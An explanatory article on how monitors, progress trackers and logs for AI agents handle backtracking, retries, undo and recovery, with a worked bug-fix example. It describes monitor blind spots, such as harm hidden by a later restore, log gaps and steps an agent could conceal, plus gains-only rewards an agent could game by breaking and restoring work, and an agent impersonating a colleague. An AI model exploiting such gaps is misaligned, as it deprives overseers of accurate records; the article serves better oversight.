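# How Oversight Tools for AI Agents Handle Backtracking, Retries, Undo and Recovery

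## How agent runs double back and how oversight tools read them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system, and reading the results. Agents seldom go straight from the instruction to the finished job. They drop one approach and return to an earlier one, repeat commands that failed, restore files they have just damaged, and correct some of their own mistakes. Developers and researchers oversee this work with software that scores progress, labels errors or checks the order of events. Much of that software treats a run as if it only moved forward.

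A step is an action and the observation it returns, along with any reasoning the agent wrote down. A trajectory, or run, is all the steps on one task, in order. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that testing should start from the trajectory, partly because any agent can produce one and partly because many failures appear nowhere else. In one of the paper's examples, an agent misunderstands the user at its first step, and nobody can tell until it falls into an endless loop.

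A monitor is a program or model that reads a run, during or after it, and raises alarms. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI used one for five months on tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system.

A progress tracker estimates how much of the task the agent has completed at each step. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test environments for agents, splits the task of putting a clean egg in a microwave into four subgoals, and the score rises from 0 to 0.25 when the agent opens the fridge and finds the egg. A trajectory classifier is a model that labels all or part of a run as normal or faulty. To test how well models can judge individual steps, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs for *AgentProcessBench*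 and had people mark each of 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful.

### Backtracking, undo, retry and recovery

Backtracking means leaving the current approach and returning to an earlier state or stage of the work. *WebOperator* (2025), which describes a system for exploring several paths through a website, uses the word for returning to a state in which the agent had earlier proposed a promising action. The system can do this without reversing anything, by jumping to the nearest saved page address and replaying only the scrolling and form filling needed to rebuild the old state.

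An undo reverses the effect of an earlier action, and how much it reverses depends on the tool. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the environment under its control and the agent's own context (the text the model works from) to a chosen checkpoint. Many effects still can't be reversed this way, such as an email that has already been sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed an answer from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

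A retry is another attempt at an action that failed or gave no usable result. Conventional programs resend the same request, so a server can recognise the duplicate by an identifying key and ignore it. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes a new request each time. The second version may differ in form or content, so the key may no longer match and the server may carry out the action twice.

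Recovery is the removal of an error or its consequences so that work can continue. An error here is something wrong in the state of the run, such as a broken file or a false belief. A failure is a breach of the task's requirements, and a run can contain many errors without ending in failure. An agent can recover by undoing a step or by taking a different route to the goal, and *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counts both. The agent does not have to notice the error. Of the 725 errors that agents in the study recovered from without help, 172 were resolved with no visible sign that the agent had noticed them. For instance, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and eventually choose the right product. An agent can also undo good work, or retry a command ten times, without recovering from any error.

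### A bug fix in eleven steps

In an invented example, an agent has to fix a bug in one file, and ten tests check whether the fix works.

| Step | Action | Result | Role in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file | Contents of the file | |
| 2 | Run the tests | 7 of 10 pass | Starting point |
| 3 | First edit | File changed | Gain |
| 4 | Run the tests | 9 of 10 pass | |
| 5 | Second edit | File changed | Error |
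| 6 | Run the tests | 5 of 10 pass | Error becomes visible |
| 7 | Restore the file as it stood after step 3 | Second edit gone | Undo, backtracking and recovery |
| 8 | Third edit | File changed | New attempt |
| 9 | Run the tests | Time out | No usable result |
| 10 | Run the same tests again | 10 of 10 pass | Retry |
| 11 | Submit | Task complete | |

Step 7 is the undo, which reverses the second edit. It is also backtracking, because the agent abandons the approach it took at step 5 and starts again from an earlier version. The same step is the recovery because it removes the damage, although no test result confirms this until step 10. Step 10 is the retry, because the agent repeats the command from step 9 without changing the code, and this time gets a result. Step 8 is a new edit rather than a retry, because the agent went back to try something else.

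Some researchers use "backtracking" to mean losing progress already made. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) compared the code at each point of a run with known correct fixes, and measured how much further the code was from those fixes than at the run's best earlier point. If the second edit overwrote part of the correct fix, their measure would rise above zero at step 5 and return to zero at step 7. In the ordinary sense, the backtracking is the repair at step 7, not the damage at step 5, so anyone comparing two tools' backtracking counts needs to know which definition each tool uses. If the agent had repaired the second edit piece by piece, their measure would have stayed positive while the code was already improving.

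### The forward-only assumption

The forward-only assumption means treating a run as if the agent never loses progress, never corrects an error, or never revisits a stage. A tool may rely on one of these beliefs without the others.

Ma and colleagues built the belief about gains into their progress rate, which is the highest score the run has reached so far (best-so-far progress). In the bug fix, with the share of passing tests as the score, the progress rate is 0.9 after step 4 and remains there after step 6, when half the tests fail. They wanted to give partial credit to runs that came close, which a plain success rate doesn't give. The peak score is fair for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to the current state of the file. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) instead counts only the subgoals that hold at the current step, so losing a correct state gives a negative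 change. By this method, the second edit in the bug fix scores −0.4.

Labeling progress by elapsed time takes even less work. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a monitor trained on labels that give only the share of the run that has elapsed, so nobody has to annotate the run. The researchers state that this requires steady progress and no scene that later recurs looking the same. All the tasks they evaluated met this condition. When they instead trained the monitor on mirrored sequences, in which one scene had more than one label, it learned nothing usable. The bug fix breaks the condition at step 7, when the file returns to its exact state after step 3. Elapsed-time labels would give those two identical files scores of 0.27 and 0.64.

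The belief that an error spoils everything after it has a history in mathematical reasoning, where researchers train models to grade solutions line by line. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) supplied labels only up to the first incorrect step. This made comparison with grading by final answer more straightforward and held down the cost of human labelling, since labellers had to find only the first mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses data that also includes labels for the later steps, with every step before the first significant error labelled correct and those after it incorrect. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) goes further and takes as an axiom that a solution with any incorrect step has a wrong answer.

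*AutoPRM* counts a step as a significant error if it puts the correct solution out of reach unless the solver revises that step. This definition allows for a later correction, but the labels ignore it. In the bug fix, the same rule marks step 5 and everything after it as wrong: the test run that exposed the problem, the restore, the edit that worked, and the submission of code that passes all ten tests.

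Fan and colleagues adopted a milder rule for agents. A step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as harmful until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. They chose this rule to make labelling less ambiguous, and two independent annotators agreed on 89.1 percent of steps. They also label a step positive if it identifies and corrects an error, and treat an unavoidable outside failure as neutral. The restore at step 7 would get a positive label, and the time-out at step 9 would probably count as neutral.

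Order checks assume that stages come in a fixed sequence. A developer writes down a reference run, such as read, test, edit, test, submit, and compares later runs with it. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes a strict mode that requires the same tool calls in the same order, and calls this kind of matching "deterministic, fast, and cost-effective" because it needs no further calls to a language model. In its agent platform documentation, IBM counts a run as successful only if the agent makes all required calls in the correct order with the expected inputs, and then summarises the result well. Some jobs need a fixed order, such as LangChain's example of an agent that must look up a policy before it authorises anything.

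The bug fix fails the strict comparison because it has eleven calls where the reference has five. An evaluation library from Pydantic is more lenient by default. It looks for the reference sequence inside the longer run and lowers the score for extra calls. It also leaves out calls that ended in an error. If the time-out counts as an error, step 9 is left out and step 10 no longer looks like a retry. Five of the remaining ten calls match the reference by tool name, so the run scores about 0.67 out of 1 even though its result is flawless.

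Scoring against a fixed reference can make recovery impossible to observe. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models chains of tool calls and scored each call against one correct run. Once a model had a wrong value, it could not reason its way back to the correct ones, because they depended on numbers hidden inside the tools. None of 580 such steps returned to the reference. A model that corrects itself a fifth of the time would have produced the same data as one that never does. They then rescored the stored answers, giving credit to any call that correctly continued from the value the model held. In the two models with enough data, the measured loss of accuracy after an error fell from 100 percent to about 15 and 32 percent, with wide margins of error.

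A tool that takes the shortcut of expecting no errors in successful runs would be right about most steps but wrong about most runs. In the successful runs that Fan and colleagues labelled, between 4 and 14 percent of steps were incorrect, depending on the source of the tasks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that 71 percent of successful runs by terminal agents had recovered from at least one error. A low error rate per step can still produce errors in most runs. If each step had an independent 5 percent chance of going wrong, about 72 percent of 25-step runs would contain at least one error.

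### False alarms and silence

An oversight tool that assumes agent runs only move forward can flag a healthy recovery as a problem, or fail to flag harm that the agent later reversed.

False alarms come mostly from treating errors as permanent and from rigid order checks. A monitor that works this way would flag the bug fix at step 5 or 6 and keep the flag until the run ends. If the alarm halts the run at step 6, it stops the agent one step before the restore. Duan and colleagues warn that outside help may interrupt an agent in this way, before it has had the chance to recover. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. A monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 2 to 3 percent of the early stretches of successful runs. One such flag in every fifty runs would give 200,000 false alerts in ten million runs. OpenAI's monitor, which looked for misconduct rather than coding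 mistakes, produced its roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from more than ten million runs.

Oversight tools can miss harmful actions when they look only at peak progress, final states, or a record without its failed calls. Suppose that at step 5 the agent had also copied a password from the file to a public web page. Step 7 restores the file, the tests pass at step 10, and best-so-far progress never dips. Someone who checks only the submitted code will find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues rightly treat such an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure whatever the final answer, whereas a malformed tool call may be an error from which the agent recovers.

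Ignoring every error the agent later repairs would therefore reduce false alarms but also hide real problems. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) judges each step on its own, so a run can contain an error and still succeed, and recovery can be measured. *ProCAP* (2026), a method for assigning credit to single steps when training agents, uses similar grading rules. They count the loss of a good result as a regression only if the agent must redo more than a local repair, and they keep severe events on record even if the agent later recovers. A monitor with both rules would let the second edit pass, because one restore fixed it, but would still report the password.

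## Keeping a record that shows undone and repeated work

A tool can evaluate a reversal only if the log records it. In the eleven-step bug fix, the run moves backward three times. The second edit loses progress at step 5, the agent restores the file at step 7, and it repeats the timed-out test command at step 10. The table compares three records of that run.

| Record | Lost progress (step 5) | Restore (step 7) | Retry (step 10) |
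|---|---|---|---|
| Final files only | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| List of actions | Not visible | Visible if the command is recognisably a restore | Two identical commands, with no reason for the repeat |
| Actions, plus the files after each step | Visible if someone runs the tests on the saved files | Visible, because the file matches step 3 | Same command on unchanged code, but no sign of the time-out |

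An agent can undo an edit by retyping the old lines with its ordinary editing tool. The list of actions then shows four edits and no restore, but the saved files show that the agent returned them to their state after step 3. The agent's own tests reveal the damage only at step 6, but a reviewer can run those tests on the saved versions and trace it to step 5. The log also needs the result of each call to explain the retry.

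### How backward moves drop out of a log

Coding agents often hand over a whole session's work as one squashed patch, which contains only the difference between the first and last versions of the files. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script to reproduce a bug and deletes the script after the fix, so it doesn't appear in the patch.

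*Tracybot* (2026) describes a tool that keeps a hidden chain of snapshots alongside the developer's commits. If the developer later rewrites the commits, the tool merges the chains and attaches them to the new commit. Before sharing a chain, it drops every snapshot that changed none of the committed files. It would therefore keep the second edit in the bug fix, which changed a committed file, but drop a failed experiment in an uncommitted scratch file.

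The client libraries that send requests to a model provider often resend failed requests automatically, and these retries can be missing from the record. *AgentRewind* records model calls at the library's entry point, so a request that failed twice and then succeeded would probably appear as one slow, successful call.

How a product stores its history determines what the record shows after a user rewinds the work. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose undo command takes the latest operation off a list in memory and reverses it. OpenDev also writes operations to a file, but Bui mentions no entry for the undo itself, so someone reading that file might see an edit but no sign that the user undid it.

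*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that keeps abandoned states in a journal after a rollback to an earlier snapshot. Users can review the abandoned work, and the agent can return to it if the rollback was a mistake. *AgentRewind* starts a new log file at each rewind, with a header that identifies the parent run and the point where the new branch begins.

Agents also lose history when they shorten their context. OpenDev replaces old tool outputs with "[pruned]" to free space. A log copied from the model's current context could therefore contain the restore at step 7 but not the test result that prompted it.

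Restarts cause similar losses. OpenDev saves a conversation every five turns by default and keeps newer messages only in memory, so a crash can erase the last few turns, including any failed action that led to the crash. *AgentRewind* restarts its own process at every rewind, so a monitor that treats each process as a separate run would count one task with two rewinds as three runs.

A record can omit parallel work or make it look like backtracking. OpenDev can run several helper agents at once, but it doesn't save their messages. Even a complete log is misleading if it puts parallel branches into one list. For example, if two agents each edit their own copy of the same file, a log sorted by time will switch between the two versions, and a simple checker would count reversals that neither agent made.

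### Retries and branches in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation from start to end. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists OpenTelemetry's fields for a call to a model, such as a conversation identifier, an error type and token counts. It has no field for the attempt number, the branch or a rewind. After a rewind, an overseer needs to know which earlier state the agent continued from. A span can name a parent, but this doesn't provide that information because the parent is the operation that started the span.

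These conventions make the text of prompts and replies optional, partly because it may contain personal information, and logging tools may let users shorten it. A log with only the default fields could show that an agent called a model repeatedly within one conversation without showing what the agent tried.

These fields come from the version on OpenTelemetry's main site, but the project has since moved the conventions. Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and that the new repository had no official release as of August 21. Developers can add their own fields for retries and branches, but should also log which version of the conventions they used.

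### Rebuilding the missing states by replay

If a log contains every edit but no saved files, someone can often rebuild the files by repeating the edits on a fresh copy. Goel and colleagues did this to find out which steps had added unnecessary code to agents' patches. They studied successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 models, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified (500 Python coding tasks) and DeepSWE (113 longer tasks in several languages).

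For each run, the researchers fetched the original version of every file in the final patch and applied the agent's edits in order. After each edit, they recorded which step had last written each line. They kept a SWE-bench Verified run only if the rebuilt files matched the submitted patch exactly, and 96.7 percent did. Most of the excluded runs had rebuilt files that differed from the patch, and five had patches containing binary files.

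Replay can also stop partway through a run. The researchers rebuilt 3,031 patches as they were when the agent's own tests first passed, and 97.3 percent of them already passed the benchmark's tests. Measures of progress such as distance from a known solution need intermediate versions like these.

Shell commands are harder to replay than edits made with an editing tool, because the log may include the command but not the lines it wrote. When a command had written a file, the researchers found the last command that named the file, then worked backwards from the file's final contents by undoing any later edits. On DeepSWE, 311 of 932 patches still contained at least one block of changes that they couldn't trace to a step.

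The 96.7 percent is a poor guide to how often replay would reveal a reversal. It covers only runs that solved their task, and the check compares only the final files. If an agent damages a file and then restores it completely, that file isn't in the patch, so the method never fetches it. In the bug fix, if the agent had made the second edit with one shell command and restored the file with another, working backwards would have recovered the restored file but not the damaged version, and the run would still have counted as an exact match.

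### Saving the files at each step

Snapshots taken during the run avoid this guesswork. The debugging tool described in *AgentStepper* (2026) commits the agent's workspace to a separate git branch after every tool call. *AgentRewind* writes a record for every model call and every tool call, and each record identifies the saved workspace before and after the call. *Tracybot* also takes a snapshot just before the agent edits anything, which keeps the developer's changes separate from the agent's.

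OpenDev's operation log records each file that the agent creates, modifies or deletes with its own tools. Each entry stores the operation's type, file path, time, identifier and the file's previous contents. OpenDev keeps the latest 50 operations in memory. Bui reports that users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so, so the limit is reasonable for an undo command. But an investigator who needs the first edit of a long run has to rely on the copy on disk, which may be missing because OpenDev keeps running if it fails to write it.

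The operation log misses changes made by shell commands, such as an install command that alters a project's list of dependencies. OpenDev therefore keeps a git repository separate from the user's. At each step that modifies files, it saves the project's file tree there and records the tree's hash, a short code computed from the contents. Identical trees have identical hashes, so in the bug fix, the hash after step 7 would equal the hash after step 3, whatever command the agent used to restore the file. Tree hashes suit this check better than commit identifiers, which also depend on the commit's time and predecessor.

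This second repository has gaps too, because it skips files that the user's own repository ignores and a scheduled cleanup removes unreferenced data older than seven days. Someone investigating two weeks later might still have the hash of the damaged version but not the file itself.

### What file snapshots miss

Some of an agent's work doesn't change the project's files. In one task from *Returning to Development States* (2026), the progress worth keeping was in a warehouse database. The researchers started five new runs from a git diff, which restores changed files but not the database, and all five failed. Five runs with no saved work also failed. When runs started from a snapshot of the whole machine, four of five succeeded. Similarly, a log of file changes wouldn't show an overseer that an agent had deleted a database table and rebuilt it.

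Whole-machine snapshots aren't always worth having. On another task in the study, where most of the progress was in the files, all four runs restored from a git diff succeeded, while runs restored from full snapshots often ran out of budget.

A rewind in *AgentRewind* doesn't undo sent messages or changes in outside services, and it leaves some local state in place too. If the workspace's top folder is a git repository, a rewind restores the files but leaves the agent's commits in the repository's history. A rewind also doesn't restore files containing secrets, because the system doesn't snapshot them.

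*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that tries out an agent's changes on a provisional copy before applying them. If the system can't roll back an operation, it either blocks the operation or logs that the agent took an action the system can't undo. An overseer needs that log entry because restoring the files won't reverse everything the agent changed.

### Rebuilding history from a squashed patch

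Sometimes the only surviving record of several commits is a single patch that combines them. In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) tested how well agents could divide such a patch back into commits. They collected 800 series of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects, with each series written by a single developer. They merged each series into one patch and gave it to the agents along with the earlier version of the code. The agents had to sort the blocks of changed lines into an ordered set of commits.

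Nearly all the resulting histories applied cleanly, but this test is easy to pass, since one giant commit would pass it too. Another score measured how closely each grouping matched the developer's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about what chance would give. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.46. Making one commit per file scored 0.34, better than two of the four agents.

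Developers can reasonably group the same changes in different ways, so a low score doesn't prove that a history is useless. For 151 of the patches, the researchers also reversed one commit at a time and checked whether each resulting test failure appeared for only one commit. With the best agent's commits, 91.7 percent of failures did, compared with 92.2 percent with the developers' own. On this measure, the best agent's history was almost as good as the developers' for isolating a fault.

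A stronger model might group the changes better, but it still wouldn't recover undone work. Lin and colleagues left backtracking out because a messy history may reflect a misunderstanding with the user rather than an agent's inability to organise changes. The agents also had to use exactly the changes in the patch. For the bug fix, the patch doesn't contain the second edit, so a perfect answer could include only the first and third.

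### A minimum log

Checking the final patch can't confirm that a log is complete. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrajMark* that very different runs can produce the same patch, and that someone can rewrite a released list of actions without changing the patch. Where a trusted program writes the log, they prefer cryptographic protections such as hash chains and signatures. In a hash chain, each record includes a hash of the one before it, so removing a record breaks the chain. With signatures, someone without the signing key can't rebuild the chain unnoticed, which matters if an agent or user has a reason to conceal a step.

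Complete logs may also collect passwords and personal data. For a sensitive file, the log can store a hash of each version, computed with a secret key, instead of the contents. The hashes can still show that the agent changed the file and then changed it back.

The fields below would make all three backward moves in the bug fix visible, and keep them visible through rewinds, restarts and parallel work.

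| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the run, the step and the step it continues from | Distinguish ordinary continuation from a rewind or a parallel branch |
| Start and end times | Show how branches overlapped and reveal slow calls that may contain hidden retries |
| Who or what started the action | Separates an agent's recovery from a user's undo or an automatic retry |
| Tool name and complete arguments | Separate an exact repeat from a changed attempt |
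| Attempt number and identifier of the first attempt | Link retries that the client software makes |
| Status and complete result | Explain why the agent tried again, such as the time-out at step 9 |
| Hashes of the state before and after, with saved contents where safe | Show that step 7 returned to the state after step 3, and let someone test the damaged version |
| Effects outside the saved state | Mark messages and other changes that a restore leaves in place |
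| Hash of the previous record, with a signature | Reveals missing or altered records |

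## Measuring progress that can be lost

The eleven-step bug fix produces five versions of the file, and the number of tests each version passes is a simple measure of progress. The agent never tests the restored version, but it is identical to the version after step 3, so it would also pass nine tests.

| Version of the file | Tests passed | Best so far | Lost ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 7 | 0 |
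| After the first edit (step 3) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| After the second edit (step 5) | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Restored (step 7) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| After the third edit (step 8) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The best-so-far column can be calculated from the number of tests passed at each step, but not the reverse. A tracker that stores only the best score can't show that the agent broke the file at step 5, or how badly.

The progress rate in Ma and colleagues' *AgentBoard* is a running maximum of this kind. Where software can compare the current state directly with the goal, as with a spreadsheet, each state's score is its similarity to the goal, from 0 to 1. For other tasks, the score is the share of subgoals met in that state.

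A running maximum gives an agent credit for the largest number of subgoals that ever held at the same time. An agent that reaches one subgoal, loses it and then reaches another gets credit for one, not two. An advantage of this method is that an agent can't raise its score by losing and regaining the same subgoal.

### Distance from a known fix

Test counts can be too coarse to show progress, since a program may fail every relevant test until the last line of a fix is in place. Gupta and colleagues instead compare the text of the code with fixes that are known to work. They list the lines that the agent has added or deleted so far, and do the same for each known fix. Two changed lines match if they have the same file, the same text and the same direction of change. The distance to the closest known fix is

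D = 1 − (changed lines of the fix that the agent has reproduced) ÷ (all changed lines of the fix)

D is 1 before the agent has edited anything and 0 once every line of some known fix is in place.

Nobody can list every correct fix, so the researchers collected as many as they could. On SWE-bench Verified, 21 models attempted each task five times, and every successful attempt supplied a fix. This covered 474 of the 500 tasks, with about 82 successful attempts per covered task. For the other 26, they used the benchmark's own fix. They merged near-identical fixes and filtered out the agents' scratch files, such as scripts for reproducing a bug. To find D partway through a run, they rebuilt the files by replaying the agent's edits.

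Suppose the known fix for the invented bug adds four lines. The first edit writes three of them, the second edit overwrites two, the restore brings those two back, and the third edit adds the last one. D starts at 1 and is then 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 after each step. The best-so-far distance, M, is the lowest value of D so far, so it starts at 1 and is then 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. B = D − M is the part of the fix that the agent once had and has now lost. It is 0.5 after the second edit and 0 everywhere else.

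Gupta and colleagues then average over many runs, lining them up by the fraction of each run that has elapsed. Their theorem states that at every point

mean D = mean M + mean B

This equation follows directly from the definition of B. The less obvious half of the theorem is that mean M equals the share of runs that have not yet come within θ of a fix, averaged over all distances θ between 0 and 1.

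To see why, take one run whose best distance so far is 0.25. It has reached every θ except those below 0.25, so it counts as "not yet" for a quarter of the possible values, which equals its best distance. Averaging over the runs gives the general result.

The theorem separates the timing of progress from its loss. An average that falls gradually may come from runs that each jump from 1 to 0 in a single edit, but at different times, and the shares for each θ show this. Mean B stays at zero throughout only if no run moves away from a fix.

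B measures how much progress is still lost, rather than whether the latest edit made things worse. After each edit, the researchers add the change in D to B, and set B to zero if the result is negative. If the agent repaired the damage from the second edit one line at a time, B would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0, while a count of backward edits would include only the edit that caused the damage.

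### Backtracking rates by model

The researchers analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models on four sets of coding tasks. They could measure distance in only about 90% of the runs because one set, Terminal-Bench 2, has no reference patches in a suitable form.

On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 80.8 percent of tasks. Among their successful runs, mean B peaked at 0.014 for Opus 4.6 and 0.047 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both peaks are low partly because most runs wrote the whole patch in one edit. A low mean can also include large reversals in a few runs. If 5 percent of runs had lost their entire fix at the same moment and the rest had lost nothing, mean B would be only 0.05.

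The appendices also give the share of edits that moved the code further from a fix, counting only edits that changed the distance. The table lists some of these rates for successful runs. SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks, which generally need larger changes than those in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 0.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
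| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 1.7% | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 2.7% | |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 0.9% | 0.3% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 9.6% | 5.9% | |
| Grok 4.7 | | | 1.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro backtracked more than three times as much as Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified when measured by peak depth, but only 1.5 times as much when measured by share of edits. GPT-5.4 hardly backtracked at all and solved 80.2 percent of tasks, slightly fewer than either of the other two models. A high backtracking rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at these tasks.

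Rates also aren't comparable across task sets. Opus 4.8's rate was 9.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro. When a whole fix fits into one edit, a single revert can remove all of it. On larger tasks, models usually work on one file at a time, so one edit seldom undoes much. Larger tasks also need more forward edits, which lowers the share of backward ones even if an agent reverses itself the same number of times.

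GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 each solved about 72 percent of DeepSWE tasks, with mean B near zero. In the median successful run, GPT-5.6 Sol was halfway to a fix after 41 percent of the run, and Grok 4.7 after 69 percent. Grok 4.7's average distance stayed close to 1 for about the first 60 percent of the run. A monitor that treats a flat score as a stall would raise false alarms on many of those runs, even though the agent hardly ever went backward.

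As a check, the researchers counted explicit revert commands as a share of edits on SWE-bench Verified. They found 14.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.7 percent for Opus 4.6 and almost none for the GPT models, close to the rates from the distance measure. The two measures could have differed, since a revert can also bring code closer to a fix, as the restore in the bug fix does. They may have agreed because many of these reverts removed correct code, perhaps to test how the program behaved without it.

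### A useful revert and a destructive edit

Gemini 3.1 Pro did this on a task from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The known fix replaces one line. The agent made that change 13 percent of the way through its run, which took D from 1 to 0. If it had submitted the code then, it would have passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Instead, it tried a harder case, and the output still looked wrong. At 27 percent, it restored the original file, and D went back to 1.

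After removing its first fix, the agent found a second bug in the same file. The code was flattening a table of numbers into a single row before shifting them. The agent fixed this at 61 percent, which brought D to 0.5. It later restored the first fix, so the final patch repaired both bugs. The second bug was outside the assigned task, so fixing it earned no extra credit on the hidden tests.

Gemini 3 Flash did the reverse on a task from Django, a web framework. Its first edit, at 15 percent of the run, exactly matched a fix that 22 successful runs had used. At 46 percent, the agent replaced that fix with a seven-line set of conditions that shared only one of the fix's twelve changed lines, which raised D from 0 to 0.92. The agent adjusted the new conditions three times but never restored the original fix, and the run failed with D at 0.9.

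At the reversal, the two runs are hard to tell apart by score, since D goes from 0 to 1 in one and from 0 to 0.92 in the other. The best-so-far distance doesn't distinguish them either, because it stays at 0 in both. A tracker based on it would show the Django task as complete for the last 85 percent of a run that failed.

### Limits of solution distance

Solution distance is a method for studying finished runs on tasks with known answers. Gupta and colleagues add each successful run's final patch to its set of known fixes so that every successful run ends at D = 0. Without this step, some successful runs ended above zero because no other run had written the fix the same way. A monitor can't take this step during a live run because the final patch doesn't exist yet.

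The measure also compares text rather than behaviour, so a correct fix that uses a different variable name or puts a check in a different place can look far from every known fix. This matters most on hard tasks, where few runs succeed and there are few known fixes to compare against. For 169 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the only reference was the benchmark's own fix. The replay also misses some edits that agents make through scripts, so its reconstruction of the middle of a run may be approximate.

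Extra lines do not affect D. The researchers designed it this way because agents often add harmless comments or tidy nearby code, and they relied on the tests to show whether additions do damage. If the second edit in the bug fix had broken the program by adding one faulty line, without changing the three correct ones, D would have stayed at 0.25 while the test count fell from nine to five.

For a live run, a developer needs a score that can be computed during the run, such as one based on passing tests or confirmed subgoals. The developer can use any such score to track current progress, best progress so far and lost ground.

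### Why rewarding gains alone invites cycles

Developers also use progress scores in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, so how they score losses affects what the agent learns to do. In the bug fix, the number of passing tests changes by +2, −4, +4 and +1. A reward that counts only the gains adds up to 7, although the net gain is 3. The agent gets another 4 each time it breaks the file and restores it, so it can collect more reward by repeating this cycle than by finishing.

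Counting only gains also inflates the total when the score is noisy. If a tracker's estimate flickers between 50 and 55 percent while nothing happens, each upward flicker adds five points.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an early example in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, but it rode in circles because they rewarded it for moving toward the goal without penalising it for moving away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

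The slides explain a remedy called potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ, such as the number of tests that pass. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's ordinary reward. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones.

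If γ is 1, the bonus is the change in potential. For the bug fix, the bonuses add up to (9 − 7) + (5 − 9) + (9 − 5) + (10 − 9). Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the total is 10 − 7 = 3. For the same reason, a cycle that returns to its starting state adds nothing to the total.

If γ is below 1, an agent rewarded by plain differences can gain by making progress and then undoing it. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent raises the number of passing tests from 5 to 9, then lowers it to 5 again. It gains 4 at once and loses 4 one step later, when the loss is discounted to 3.6, so its net gain is 0.4. If the bonus is instead γ times the new count minus the old count, the two bonuses are 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1 and 0.9 × 5 − 9 = −4.5. The second is discounted to −4.05, so the total is −0.95. An agent that leaves the file alone for two steps, with five tests passing throughout,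 also gets −0.95, so the cycle no longer earns more than doing nothing.

Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀ × (final potential) − (initial potential). If the designer sets the potential after the end of a run to zero, the total is the negative of the initial potential, whatever the agent did. The bonus therefore can't change which strategy is best. Ng and colleagues proved this, and also that no other form of bonus for moving between states can guarantee it for every task.

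Because the final potential is zero, an agent that stops halfway keeps no credit for partial progress. The bonuses only provide the feedback earlier, so the agent learns from a good or bad edit before the run ends.

### Net progress as a reward

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, wanted agents to keep that credit. They trained agents that inspect a series of images, store what they find and use it later to answer a question. Each task is a graph of subgoals, and a subgoal counts only while its own evidence and all its prerequisites are valid. If the agent corrupts a stored observation, it loses credit for that subgoal and for every later one that depends on it. Progress is the weighted share of subgoals that count, plus some partial credit for retrieving the right records. The reward for each action is

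(progress after the action) − (progress before it) − e/n

where n is the number of subgoals, and e is 1 if the action fails, breaks the rules or gives a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. Over a run, the rewards add up to final progress minus initial progress, minus 1/n for each error. Losing a subgoal and regaining it earns nothing, and the agent still pays for any errors along the way.

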